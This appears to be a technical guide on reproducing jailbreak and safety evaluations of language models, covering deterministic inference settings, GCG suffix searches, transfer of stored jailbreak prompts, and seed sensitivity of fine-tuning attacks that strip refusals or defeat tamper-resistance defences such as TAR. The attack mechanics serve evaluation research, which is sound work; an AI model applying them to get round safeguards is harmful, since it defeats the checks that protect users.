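The published figures range from 0.16% to 88%, largely because they count different things.

| What the study counts | What changed between the runs | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that differ | A repeat run with greedy decoding | 42 to 88% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Texts that differ | A replay of stored attack prompts | 6.3% | Alotaibi and Ahmed |
| Verdicts that flip | A repeat run with greedy decoding | 1.0 to 4.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
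| Verdicts that flip, by automatic rules | The batch, 15 models | 0 to 2.39% | Kadadekar |
| Verdicts that flip, after human review | The batch, three small models | About 0.16% | Kadadekar |
| Verdicts that flip on identical text | Only the call to the judge | 4.7% | Alotaibi and Ahmed |
| ASR | Local or hosted copy of the model | At most 1 to 3% | *JailbreakBench* |
| ASR | The inference engine, one reasoning model | Up to 8.9 points | *The Silent Hyperparameter* |

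The first two kinds of count are linked by a simple product:

share of verdicts that flip = share of texts that change × chance that a changed text gets a new verdict

Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, a changed text had about a 1 to 10% chance of getting a new verdict. If the same range applied to the 6.3% of texts that changed in the replay, between 0.06 and 0.65% of verdicts would have flipped. Kadadekar's rates for the three small models, 0.51% before review and 0.16% after, fall inside this estimated range. The estimate is rough because the studies used different models and prompts, and a hosted judge may have caused some of the flips Zhang and colleagues counted.

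The ASR changes less than the individual verdicts do, as in the ten-prompt example in the first section. Kadadekar's 15-model study had 240 flips with a known direction, but the net change was 78. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, DeepSeek gave different final answers under Ollama and Transformers to 27.4% of the GSM8K questions, but the scores differed by 16.6 points.

The statement in *JailbreakBench* therefore holds for the ASR of a typical chat model that runs on one setup. At Kadadekar's corrected rate, a test of 100 prompts would have about one real flip in every six comparisons between batches, and even the least stable of the 15 models would have two or three apparent flips per comparison. The statement doesn't hold for the text of the replies, and it is little help in predicting the effect of a change of engine, where defaults can change every prompt. Sampling causes many more flips,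 with roughly 8 to 15% of verdicts changing between two runs at temperature 1.

Inconsistent labels from the judge can easily hide effects of this size. A judge that changes 4.7% of its labels when rescoring identical replies produces about five flips per 100 prompts, nearly 30 times Kadadekar's corrected rate. A tester comparing two runs should therefore compare the texts first, reuse the stored verdict wherever they match, and have someone read the replies whose text and label both changed. With greedy decoding and 100 prompts, there will usually be no more than a handful of these replies.

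## Settings that make generation repeatable, and their cost

Controlling the arithmetic used to generate replies means fewer of them change between runs. Some of the controls take one line of code. Running prompts one at a time is slower, FP32 is slower and uses more memory, and special kernels work only with certain engines and GPUs.

### Seeds and PyTorch's deterministic mode

A script can set the main PyTorch controls before it loads the model:

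```python
import os
os.environ["CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG"] = ":4096:8"  # before any GPU work

import torch
from transformers import set_seed

set_seed(0)                                    # Python, NumPy and PyTorch
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)       # repeatable, or an error
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False         # no timing of convolutions
torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32 = False  # matters only in FP32
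```

`set_seed` seeds the random number generators of Python, NumPy and PyTorch. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that some libraries create their own NumPy generators, which need separate seeds. Seeding adds no overhead, but it has no effect on greedy decoding.

With `use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, PyTorch uses only algorithms that always give the same output for the same input on the same software and hardware. If an operation has no such algorithm, the script stops with an error. PyTorch's reference page *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists cumulative sums of floating-point numbers on a GPU among the affected operations. Top-p sampling needs such a sum, so a script with `top_p` below 1 may stop with this error. Passing `warn_only=True` avoids the error, but PyTorch's faster attention routines then still run non-repeatable code.

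This mode does little for text generation, because the forward pass normally repeats exactly without it. According to PyTorch, all four of its attention backends are deterministic in the forward pass, but three are nondeterministic by default in the backward pass. The mode is therefore more useful for attacks that need gradients.

The mode can change a greedy reply. It disables the attention backend from cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural network library, even when the script computes no gradients. PyTorch then uses another backend, which adds the numbers in a different order. Two runs that should match therefore need the same value for this setting.

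The first line of the script sets `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`, which fixes the working memory of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. Without the value `:4096:8` or `:16:8`, a few GPU operations could vary between runs, and in older PyTorch releases they raised an error in deterministic mode. PyTorch's reproducibility page no longer mentions the variable. It uses only a little GPU memory, so there is no reason to remove it from a script that already has it.

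If `cudnn.benchmark` is on, cuDNN times several convolution algorithms and uses the fastest, so random variation in the timings can change which one it chooses. Turning the setting off may reduce speed somewhat. Llama and similar text models contain no convolutions, so the setting matters mainly for models that also process images.

Transformers combines most of these controls in `enable_full_determinism(seed)`, a function meant for training. It also sets `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1`, which makes the CPU wait for each GPU operation to finish. This can slow generation considerably because generation launches many short operations. PyTorch's *CUDA Environment Variables* describes the variable as a debugging aid. The separate lines above are enough for a greedy test.

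PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with the same seeds. An upgrade can also make a repeatable operation unrepeatable. *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a post on PyTorch's user forum, reports that after an upgrade from version 2.8 to 2.12, the gradient calculation for some embedding layers no longer gave identical results each time.

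These settings don't make a reply independent of its batch either, because "deterministic" means that identical inputs give identical outputs, and a batch of a different size is a different input.

### One prompt at a time, or the same batches every time

Running each prompt alone eliminates batching and padding. In Transformers, the tester passes one prompt per call to `generate()`. In vLLM, setting `max_num_seqs=1` has the same effect if prefix caching is off.

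This method needs no special software, but it is slow. At each step the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, whether it is generating one reply or 25. A 7-billion-parameter model in BF16 has 14 GB of weights, and the A100 in the tests by Cooper and colleagues reads 1,555 GB per second, so a step takes at least 9 milliseconds. For 100 replies of 512 tokens each, the minimum times are:

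| Method | Steps | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt at a time | 100 × 512 = 51,200 | 7 minutes 41 seconds |
| Four batches of 25 | 4 × 512 = 2,048 | 18 seconds |

Real runs take longer, especially in Transformers, but a test of 100 prompts remains practical. A test with 10,000 samples per prompt does not.

The tester can instead keep the batches and make them identical in every run. This requires storing which prompts go in each batch and in what order. If the last batch is short, the tester can fill it with dummy prompts. Anyone who later removes a prompt should replace it with a dummy of the same token length, so that the other prompts keep the same batch size and padding.

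Fixed batches work in Transformers because a finished reply keeps its row until the whole batch is done. vLLM replaces finished replies with new ones, so the number of prompts processed together changes during the run, even with a fixed limit of 32. Cooper and colleagues used that limit, and some of their repeated runs on the same GPU still differed.

Neither method helps when the GPU, the library or the engine changes.

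### FP32

Loading the model with `dtype=torch.float32` shrinks rounding differences whatever their cause, so it helps when the batch size, GPU model or number of GPUs changes. According to Yuan and colleagues, it doubles memory use and inference time compared with BF16.

FP32 makes changed tokens rare, but only exact numerical agreement rules them out. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens at risk is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding differences, so making those differences ten times smaller leaves about a tenth as many changed tokens.

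Longer replies are more likely to diverge. Yuan and colleagues found that, on three sets of coding problems, the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct diverged on 96 to 100% of the problems in BF16 and on 3 to 7% in FP32. A reasoning model allowed up to 32,768 tokens diverged on 30% of the hardest set even in FP32.

A model run in FP32 differs slightly from the one most users run, but the change in precision doesn't seem to affect the average result much. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on five benchmarks, with six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On four of the benchmarks, all the FP32 scores fell within the range of the BF16 scores. The benchmarks tested mathematics and coding, so a safety tester should check that the refusal rate is also similar at both precisions.

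For a sampled test, taking more samples may be a better use of computing time than switching to FP32. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of a model's mean accuracy across the six setups was 1.7 percentage points in BF16 with 16 samples per problem. Switching to FP32 reduced it to 1.2 points, while staying in BF16 and taking 64 samples reduced it to 0.4. Yuan and colleagues recommend several samples and error bars where resources allow, and FP32 for a single greedy run.

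**TF32.** A tester who chooses FP32 must also make sure the GPU uses it. NVIDIA GPUs since the A100 can multiply FP32 matrices in a faster format called TF32, which keeps only 10 fraction bits, the same number as FP16. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, the largest error with TF32 was about 160 times the largest error with true FP32.

The `allow_tf32` line in the script turns off TF32 for PyTorch's own matrix multiplications, but the environment variable `TORCH_ALLOW_TF32_CUBLAS_OVERRIDE=1` can force it back on.

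The line also doesn't affect kernels written in Triton, a GPU programming language that vLLM and PyTorch's compiler use. Cooper and colleagues turned TF32 off in PyTorch on every machine, then ran Triton kernels that didn't specify a precision. In all nine test cases, the results matched TF32 bit for bit. Each Triton kernel needs its own `input_precision="ieee"` setting to use full precision.

### LayerCast

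LayerCast, a method that Yuan and colleagues released as a patch for vLLM, avoids storing the whole model in FP32 by keeping the weights of the linear layers in BF16. When the model reaches a layer, LayerCast converts that layer's weights exactly to FP32, multiplies, and discards the converted copy.

The team ran the same reasoning model with each method on two and four A100s, at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these six setups, in percentage points.

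| Benchmark | BF16 | FP32 | LayerCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 5.44 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 1.69 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 1.76 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

LayerCast was about as stable as FP32 on three benchmarks and somewhat less stable on the other two, though still far more stable than BF16. The team reports that with LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged and memory use was 34% lower than with FP32.

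It doesn't save time. Cooper and colleagues point out that at every step the GPU writes an FP32 copy of each weight matrix to memory and then reads it back, so it moves at least as much data as in ordinary FP32. They also found that the released code leaves the output layer in FP32, which uses about 1 GiB more memory than necessary for an 8-billion-parameter model with a large vocabulary.

LayerCast still uses NVIDIA's standard matrix kernels, so the order of addition can change with the batch and the GPU. On the A100 and H100, every batch size above 1 that Cooper and colleagues tried changed at least some bits. The changes were too small to alter any reply when they repeated their tests on the same GPU.

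### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition, so the precision can stay at BF16. The kernels from Thinking Machines use one configuration for matrix multiplications of every size and never split a sum along K. In attention, they split sums into fixed-size parts, as described earlier, and write new keys and values to the cache before attention starts. This keeps the sums the same whether a token was already in the cache or has just arrived.

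A single kernel configuration can't suit every matrix size, so using one for all of them reduces speed. Thinking Machines measured a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication speed compared with cuBLAS, with larger losses at very small batch sizes. The company hadn't optimized its kernels, so optimization might bring the loss below 20%.

The cost for a whole run was higher. Thinking Machines had vLLM generate 1,000 replies of 90 to 110 tokens with Qwen3-8B on one GPU:

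| Configuration | Time |
|---|---|
| Standard vLLM | 26 seconds |
| First batch-invariant version | 55 seconds |
| With a better attention kernel | 42 seconds |

The last version took 42 seconds, about 1.6 times as long as standard vLLM. The company attributes much of the slowdown to attention code not yet optimized for vLLM. Running the prompts one at a time would take much longer. Qwen3-8B has about 16 GB of weights in BF16, and the GPU must read all of them to generate each token, so an H100 that reads 2,000 GB per second would need at least 13 minutes to generate the same 100,000 or so tokens.

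vLLM now includes this feature. The tester sets an environment variable before starting the engine:

```bash
VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1 vllm serve meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
```

According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta. It works on NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher (the A100 and later) and on AMD Instinct and Intel GPUs. An earlier version required an H100 or newer. The developers have tested it on Llama 3.1 and 3.2, gpt-oss, and many models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and other families. They say it may reduce speed but give no figure.

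Sampled replies can also be reproduced. vLLM accepts a seed for each request, and with batch invariance enabled, the reply to a seeded request shouldn't depend on the other requests in the batch.

The feature also covers models that run on several GPUs, where vLLM adds the GPUs' partial results in a fixed order. Results then don't depend on the batch, but they can still change with the number of GPUs. One documented gap affects models that use a 16-bit format and have internal vectors whose length isn't a multiple of 8, though none of the tested models is affected.

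vLLM's batch invariance is a beta feature and needs checking on the tester's own hardware. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPU with batch invariance on, but passed on other hardware. The test compared greedy output from an engine that processed one token at a time with output from one that processed four. A tester can run 20 prompts individually, then in a full batch, and compare the token IDs, which should all match if batch invariance is working.

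SGLang has a similar mode, enabled with `--enable-deterministic-inference`. PyTorch's reproducibility page lists no such setting. Thinking Machines published a library, `batch-invariant-ops`, that replaces most of the relevant PyTorch operations without changes to the model's code. The first release did not cover attention, so it could make only the matrix multiplication in a Transformers script batch-invariant.

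### LLM-42

*LLM-42* lets the engine generate text with fast, ordinary kernels and checks the result afterwards. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the system periodically recomputes the recent tokens in a calculation of fixed shape, which always adds numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the system resumes generating from that point.

If a check covers 32 tokens and batching has changed the 20th, the system keeps the first 19, replaces the 20th with the token from the fixed calculation and discards the other 12. If each token had a 0.5% chance of changing, about 15% of 32-token checks would find a difference, so the system would keep most of the tokens it generated quickly.

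The checks run only on requests that need repeatable output, which suits a server that handles safety tests alongside other work. A laboratory that needs every reply to be repeatable gains less from this. *LLM-42* doesn't address differences between GPU models.

### ReproFuse

Batch-invariant BF16 kernels can still give different results on an A100 and an H100, because the two GPUs' matrix units round differently. ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues presented in September 2026, aims to produce the same bits on both. It replaces vLLM's linear layers, where most of the calculation takes place.

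Like LayerCast, ReproFuse stores weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It converts the weights inside the multiplication kernel, in the GPU's registers, so the GPU never writes an FP32 copy to memory. The kernel uses ordinary multiply-add instructions instead of the matrix units, and the IEEE-754 floating-point standard defines the results of those instructions bit for bit.

ReproFuse also keeps the order of addition constant. The automatic search for the fastest kernel settings can select different settings even on the same machine. When the team ran the search three times on an A100, the selected settings changed for one of nine matrix shapes. ReproFuse skips the search and chooses settings from the matrix sizes alone.

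For small batches, the kernel splits long sums into parts and adds the partial sums in a fixed order. In the team's tests, a version that adds each part as soon as it is ready usually gave 50 different results in 50 runs on identical input, and it was slightly slower.

The team repeated its comparison of the A100, L40S and H100 with ReproFuse. All replies matched across the three GPUs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and in the other, one reply in 1,319 differed. With LayerCast, replies differed in five combinations, on up to 0.51% of problems.

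The logits sometimes differed across GPUs even when the text was identical. Logits from the A100 and L40S matched bit for bit at 98.4% of the positions, but those from the H100 matched them at only 9.6%, so an audit that hashes the logits would still fail between an A100 and an H100. ReproFuse does not replace the attention and normalization kernels, and vLLM selects different ones for the H100. An attention kernel on the H100 caused the single changed reply.

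ReproFuse is batch-invariant during generation for up to 64 prompts. At 65 it switches to another configuration, and the results change.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. The paper compares it with ordinary BF16 only in a chart. If LayerCast takes twice as long as BF16, as FP32 does, ReproFuse would take about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as BF16 on the A100 and H100. The true figure is probably higher, because converting the weights makes LayerCast slower than plain FP32. The tests each used a single NVIDIA GPU, so they don't show whether the results hold for a model split across several GPUs or on AMD hardware.

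### Choosing a setup

| Remedy | Change of batch | Change of GPU model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | No effect on rounding; they fix only the random draws | No effect | None |
| PyTorch's deterministic mode | No effect | No effect | Some operations slow down or raise an error |
| One prompt at a time | Removes the variation | No effect | Often more than ten times slower than large batches |
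| Fixed batches | Removes the variation in Transformers | No effect | Every edit to the list needs a dummy prompt |
| FP32 | Greatly reduces it | Greatly reduces it | Twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | Greatly reduces it | Greatly reduces it | 34% less memory than FP32, but no faster |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Remove the variation | No effect | 1.6 times the time in Thinking Machines' test |
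| *LLM-42* | Removes the variation | No effect | Extra calculation for the requests it checks |
| ReproFuse | Removes it for up to 64 prompts | Removes nearly all of it | Perhaps 1.4 to 1.7 times the time of BF16, or more |

These settings do not correct a wrong template, an inherited repetition penalty or a faulty attention mask, so a model run with one of these faults will give the same wrong reply every time.

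A small laboratory with one GPU can run the test in Transformers, one prompt at a time, in the format the developer published. It should fix the library versions and, for sampled replies, set a new seed before each one. If the GPU has enough memory, a second greedy run in FP32 with TF32 off is worth the time. Many replies will differ between the two runs, but if the verdict on a prompt also differs, it probably depends on a near-tie, and someone should read both replies. The FP32 replies are also the ones a team with another GPU is most likely to reproduce word for word.

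A large laboratory that generates hundreds of thousands of replies needs to run prompts in batches. It can use vLLM with batch invariance on, with one GPU type and the same number of GPUs for each copy of the model. Batch-invariant kernels eliminated all 22 recurring flips in Kadadekar's test. The laboratory should run 20 prompts alone and in a full batch, and compare the results, after every update to vLLM, the GPU driver or the hardware. If its machines have different GPUs, it can keep each comparison between models on one GPU type and rerun the prompts with changed verdicts in FP32. ReproFuse could eventually replace the FP32 reruns, but nobody has published a test of it on refusals.

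## Repeating an attack that searches for its own prompt

With a fixed list of prompts, a second team can start from the same text as the first. But many attacks search for a prompt that works on the model being tested, and a tiny difference early in the search can lead to a completely different prompt.

### How GCG searches

GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looks for a suffix that makes the reply open with a phrase that accepts the request, such as "Sure, here is an article". It measures its progress with a loss:

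loss = −log P(target phrase | prompt)

The loss falls as the phrase becomes more likely. At a probability of 1% it is 4.6, and at 50% it is 0.7.

Each step starts with a backward pass. The program uses the gradients to estimate how much each possible token swap would lower the loss, and shortlists the k most promising tokens for each position in the suffix. It then draws B swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model with each one to get the exact loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss.

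Suppose the suffix has 20 tokens, k is 256 and B is 512. The shortlist then holds 5,120 swaps, and each step tries about a tenth of them. Two runs with different seeds would choose the same swap in the first step only about 5% of the time, so after that they are usually improving different suffixes.

### Why two runs with the same seed can diverge

Each request needs its own seed, as with sampled replies. Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave each defence a separate seed. In an earlier version of their study, searches against different defences shared a random stream, so two searches could repeat each other and make the defences look more alike than they were.

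Even with the same random draws, the gradients can differ between runs because common attention kernels add numbers in no fixed order during the backward pass. A small difference can replace the last token on the shortlist. It can also swap two neighbouring entries, so the same random number picks a different token. PyTorch's deterministic mode helps prevent this.

Rounding differences can also decide which candidate the program keeps as the best when two have almost the same loss. Every later gradient then comes from a different suffix. If rounding changed the choice in 1% of steps, only 22% of 150-step searches would stay identical to the end.

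GPU memory affects this rounding because it can limit how many of the B candidates a program scores in one batch. Some programs shrink the batches automatically when memory runs out, so the same configuration file can lead to different batch sizes on a 24 GB and an 80 GB GPU. A tester with a small GPU may also reduce B itself, which weakens the search because it tries fewer swaps per step.

Many searches stop at the first success, so a borderline verdict can end one run and let another continue. Zou and colleagues' method for finding one suffix that works on many requests depends on verdicts even more. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones, so a single flipped verdict changes the loss used in the next steps.

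### How much the results vary between searches

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this variation with a genetic search, which combines and mutates ready-made sentences and uses no gradients. They ran it with three seeds on 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, without any safeguard. About 74% of the attempts succeeded.

At most 2% of the prompts that the searches found matched between any two runs. The sets of requests on which the attack succeeded overlapped much more. Their correlations were 0.56 to 0.66 across the three pairs of runs, with a mean of 0.62, where 1 means that two runs succeeded on exactly the same requests and 0 means no relationship. At a success rate of 74%, a correlation of 0.62 means that about 15 of 100 requests had different outcomes in two runs.

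The judge caused only a small part of the disagreement between runs, since grading the same replies twice gave a correlation of 0.93. Much of the agreement between runs comes from the requests, since some are easy to get answered with almost any prompt and others are hard. In a statistical model of all the searches, with and without safeguards, the choice of request explained 69% of the variance in success.

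A very high attack success rate (ASR) leaves little room for such variation. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator of attack suffixes and sampled from it with five seeds. On Llama-2-13b-chat, the mean ASR was 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A single run of a rival attack reached 99%, so this test can't rank the two. All five runs used the same trained generator, and retraining it might have added more variation.

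### Three claims that need different evidence

A paper that calls an attack "reproducible" may be making any of these claims:

| Claim | How to test it | What the original team should save | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored prompt still works (replay) | Send it to the same checkpoint | The full prompt as text and token IDs, decoding settings, reply and verdict | The verdict on each prompt |
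| The search finds a working prompt again (rerun) | Run the same code with several seeds | Seeds, starting suffix, token IDs and loss at every step, k, B, scoring batch size, stopping rule and budget | The share of requests broken, and its spread across seeds |
| Another implementation reaches a similar rate | Write the attack again from its description | All of the above, the original code and the judge's settings | ASR at the same budget |

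Replaying an attack's stored prompts and rerunning its search are separate tests, and an attack can pass one and fail the other. A replay may succeed even though the search rarely works, while a rerun may succeed on the same number of requests with prompts that have nothing in common with the stored ones. A replay needs the token IDs as well as the text, because a search can find token sequences that the tokenizer never produces from text.

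Saving the token IDs at every step helps explain a failed rerun. The tester can find the first step at which the two runs' suffixes differ and score both candidates again in one batch. Nearly equal losses suggest that rounding caused the difference. A large gap suggests that one run never tried the better candidate because its gradients or random draws were different.

*AdversariaLLM* saves these IDs and, by default, tests the prompt at every step instead of only at the end. It also records how many forward passes and arithmetic operations the attack used and how long it took. Unlike the elapsed time, the operation count doesn't depend on the GPU.

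The toolbox reports the compute used to find the prompt separately from the compute used to sample replies to it. A GCG search of 150 steps with 512 candidates per step scores 76,800 candidates and may then need only one reply. Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and samples many replies, uses most of its compute on sampling. A paper that reports only "150 steps" omits the number of candidates per step (B), and a team that used 256 instead of 512 would do half as much searching.

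The search that produced a starting prompt also counts toward the attack's budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed started their searches against protected models with prompts from the searches on the unprotected model. With one weak safeguard, a system prompt that encourages refusal, the ASR was 75%, compared with 74% without it. The extra searching can explain the increase, so the result isn't evidence that the safeguard made the model less safe.

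### Rebuilding 30 attacks from their papers

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the third claim on a large scale. Their system uses language models to turn a paper about an attack into a program. One model plans the program, another writes it and a third checks it against the plan. The team rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 of them with access to the original code, and tested each with settings as close as possible to those in its paper.

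The new ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than 10. The team reports an average absolute gap of 5.7 points, but three of the listed gaps don't match the rates beside them, and recalculating them makes the average 5.9.

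The near-zero mean also depends on a one-sided correction. If a rebuilt attack's rate was more than 10 points too low, the system tried once more to repair it, but it did not do this when a rate was too high. For six difficult attacks, the extra attempt reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which would raise the mean for all 30 by about 1.7 points.

The largest positive gap came from SATA-MLM, an attack whose ASR rose from 68% to 88%. The team attributes this to more reliable retries and a more consistent choice of the word the attack hides, which reduced invalid replies and early refusals. The largest shortfall was in ISA, whose ASR fell from 72% to 56%. Its main logic matched the original code, so the team suspects the message format, the default reply length and the way the program assembles its prompts.

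For five selected attacks, the system's average ASR was 66.5% when it had only the paper and 86.3% when it also had the original code. The papers reported an average of 77.0%. The code raised the ASR of GTA, a complicated attack, by 48.6 points but added only about 5 points to two simpler ones. The team chose some of these attacks because their gains were large, so the average probably exaggerates the usual benefit.

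These results don't cover GCG, because the system has no access to gradients. The matched tests also ran on hosted models, mostly from OpenAI, and those models may have changed since the original papers. For GCG on local weights, the best comparison is *AdversariaLLM*'s test of corrected tokenization, described earlier.

### Stored prompts and retrained models

A successful replay shows that a prompt breaks one checkpoint. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models to find out whether such a prompt would also break a model trained again in the same way.

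Each model had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on one of 25 datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset and two seeds for the later safety training. The team sampled 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections. They calculated how often each prompt avoided a refusal and correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise.

| Relationship between the two models | Correlation of rates | A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one also does so on the other | The best attack template is the same |
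|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, new safety-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Same data, new pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Different data | 0.779 | 58.7% | Not reported |

Most of the drop comes from a new pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The last column compares 91 templates, which are fixed texts that can be wrapped around any request. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so sampling noise explains some of the changes in which template wins.

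Reusing the seed made the models only slightly more alike. The team pretrained one model twice more with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The three models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that data. The two new runs used the same kind of GPU and still differed, so small numerical differences during training were enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

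The average non-refusal rate depends more on the pretraining data than results on individual prompts do. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in the models' average rates, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%, though all three estimates have wide margins of error. Comparing one model from each of two data sets still ranked the sets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

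The automated judge missed many refusals, so it put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%. An audit of its labels lowered this to 27.8%. Two of the researchers also labeled outputs from four models, and their labels still showed a clear difference between pretraining runs. The effect also appeared at 150 and 300 million parameters, but nobody has tested it at the model sizes most safety studies use.

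The prompts in this study weren't optimized for any of the 150 models. A GCG suffix tuned to one checkpoint might transfer less well. To find suffixes that work more widely, Zou and colleagues optimized them on several requests and models at once. They report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude. Showing that a stored prompt breaks another model, even a retrained version of the same one, therefore requires testing it on that model.

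### Seeds and trainer code in fine-tuning attacks

Someone who has the weights can also run a fine-tuning attack, in which a short training run on harmful examples, or sometimes even harmless ones, removes the model's refusals. Some developers have tried to build models that resist this.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two such defences, RepNoise and TAR. They replicated the original RepNoise result, which had no randomness because the test always used the training examples in the same order. They then shuffled the examples with five different seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

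TAR is meant to keep a model from regaining knowledge about biological weapons. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, the level of guessing. The original paper reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score without TAR.

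In both cases, the published figures fell within the range of the new runs. They were correct results from single runs, but they didn't support a claim that the defence holds. An attacker can repeat the training five times and keep the most harmful model, so a study of such a defence should report the worst result across seeds as well as the average.

Changing the training code also made the attacks succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues replaced the original teams' trainers with Hugging Face's standard one and kept the main settings. Against TAR, raising the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, then lowering it, also made the attack reliable. The defence had caused very large gradients in the first steps, and the slower increase avoided them.

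Later work found the same sensitivity to seeds. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared its own defence, BECON, with RepNoise and reran the two attacks in which RepNoise had looked better. The table shows the harmfulness scores after each attack (lower scores are safer).

| Seed | RepNoise, 20 epochs | BECON, 20 epochs | RepNoise, learning rate 0.00005 | BECON, learning rate 0.00005 |
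|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| Second | 44.4 | 24.6 | 46.2 | 33.1 |
| Third | 36.9 | 24.6 | 42.2 | 32.9 |
| Mean | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.7 | 33.4 |

In both attacks, RepNoise was safer with the first seed and less safe with the other two. The paper's main results for open weights still come from one seed, and three seeds are too few to estimate the spread across seeds well.

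Comparing papers is harder still. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) collected the settings of earlier fine-tuning attacks and found that they differed in model, data, text length, batch size and more. One study ran extensive attacks but didn't report the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps. Another team would need all of these to repeat a fine-tuning attack, along with the seed, the order of the examples, the learning-rate schedule and the exact trainer version.

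The model should also be scored during training, not only at the end. *TamperTest*, a framework built on Inspect, measures safety and general ability throughout the attack. Two defences with the same final score may have failed at very different points, and a test that stops after 100 steps can miss a failure at step 500.

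## Recording a run, comparing it with another and reporting the result

A tester can find out why two runs differ only with enough information about both. The tester has to save most of it during the test, because an ASR doesn't reveal the batches or the template's date.

### A complete run record

A record can consist of one file for the whole run and one entry per prompt. This example describes a made-up greedy test of 100 requests, with shortened hashes:

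```json
{
  "run": "A", "started": "2026-10-07T09:14:02Z",
  "prompts": {"file": "requests.jsonl", "sha256": "c05d…", "count": 100},
  "model": {
    "repo": "organization/model-name",
    "commit": "3f9c…", "tokenizer_commit": "3f9c…",
    "dtype": "bfloat16", "quantization": null,
    "attention": "sdpa", "sdpa_kernel": "FLASH_ATTENTION",
    "device_map": {"": 0}
  },
  "template": {"file": "template.jinja", "sha256": "b81e…",
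               "date_string": "26 Jul 2024"},
  "generation": {
    "do_sample": false, "num_beams": 1, "repetition_penalty": 1.0,
    "max_new_tokens": 512, "eos_token_id": [128001, 128008, 128009]
  },
  "seed": 0,
  "batches": {"size": 25, "padding_side": "left", "order": "batches.json"},
  "machine": {"gpu": "NVIDIA H100 80GB", "count": 1, "driver": "580.95.05"},
  "software": {
    "container": "sha256:77ad…", "cuda": "13.0",
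    "torch": "2.12.0", "transformers": "5.17.0",
    "deterministic_mode": false, "tf32": false
  },
  "judge": {"repo": "organization/judge-name", "commit": "e240…",
            "prompt_sha256": "19fa…", "dtype": "bfloat16",
            "batch_size": 1, "threshold": 0.5}
}
```

The recorded generation settings should be the ones `generate()` used after combining the script, the checkpoint and the library defaults. The container packages the test's software, and its digest is a hash that identifies that exact package. The digest doesn't cover the GPU driver, which belongs to the host machine. `nvidia-smi` prints the driver version, and `torch.version.cuda` gives the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU computing software, that PyTorch was built for.

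Each prompt then gets an entry like this one:

```json
{
  "prompt_id": 17, "batch": 0, "row": 16,
  "input_ids": [128000, 128006, 9125, "…", 78191, 128007, 271],
  "reply_ids": [40, 649, 956, 1520, 449, 430, 13, 128009],
  "reply": "I can't help with that.",
  "top_two": [[20.125, 20.0], "…"],
  "judge_input_sha256": "5c77…", "judge_output": "safe",
  "p_harm": 0.02, "verdict": "refused"
}
```

`top_two` holds the two highest logits at each step. For this reply, "I" led by only 0.125 at the first token, so a reader can see that the refusal depended on a near-tie. For a 512-token reply in FP32, the top two logits take about 4 KB. Saving every logit would take 263 MB, because Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and 100 such replies would take 26 GB.

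| Field | Fault that a reader can detect with it |
|---|---|
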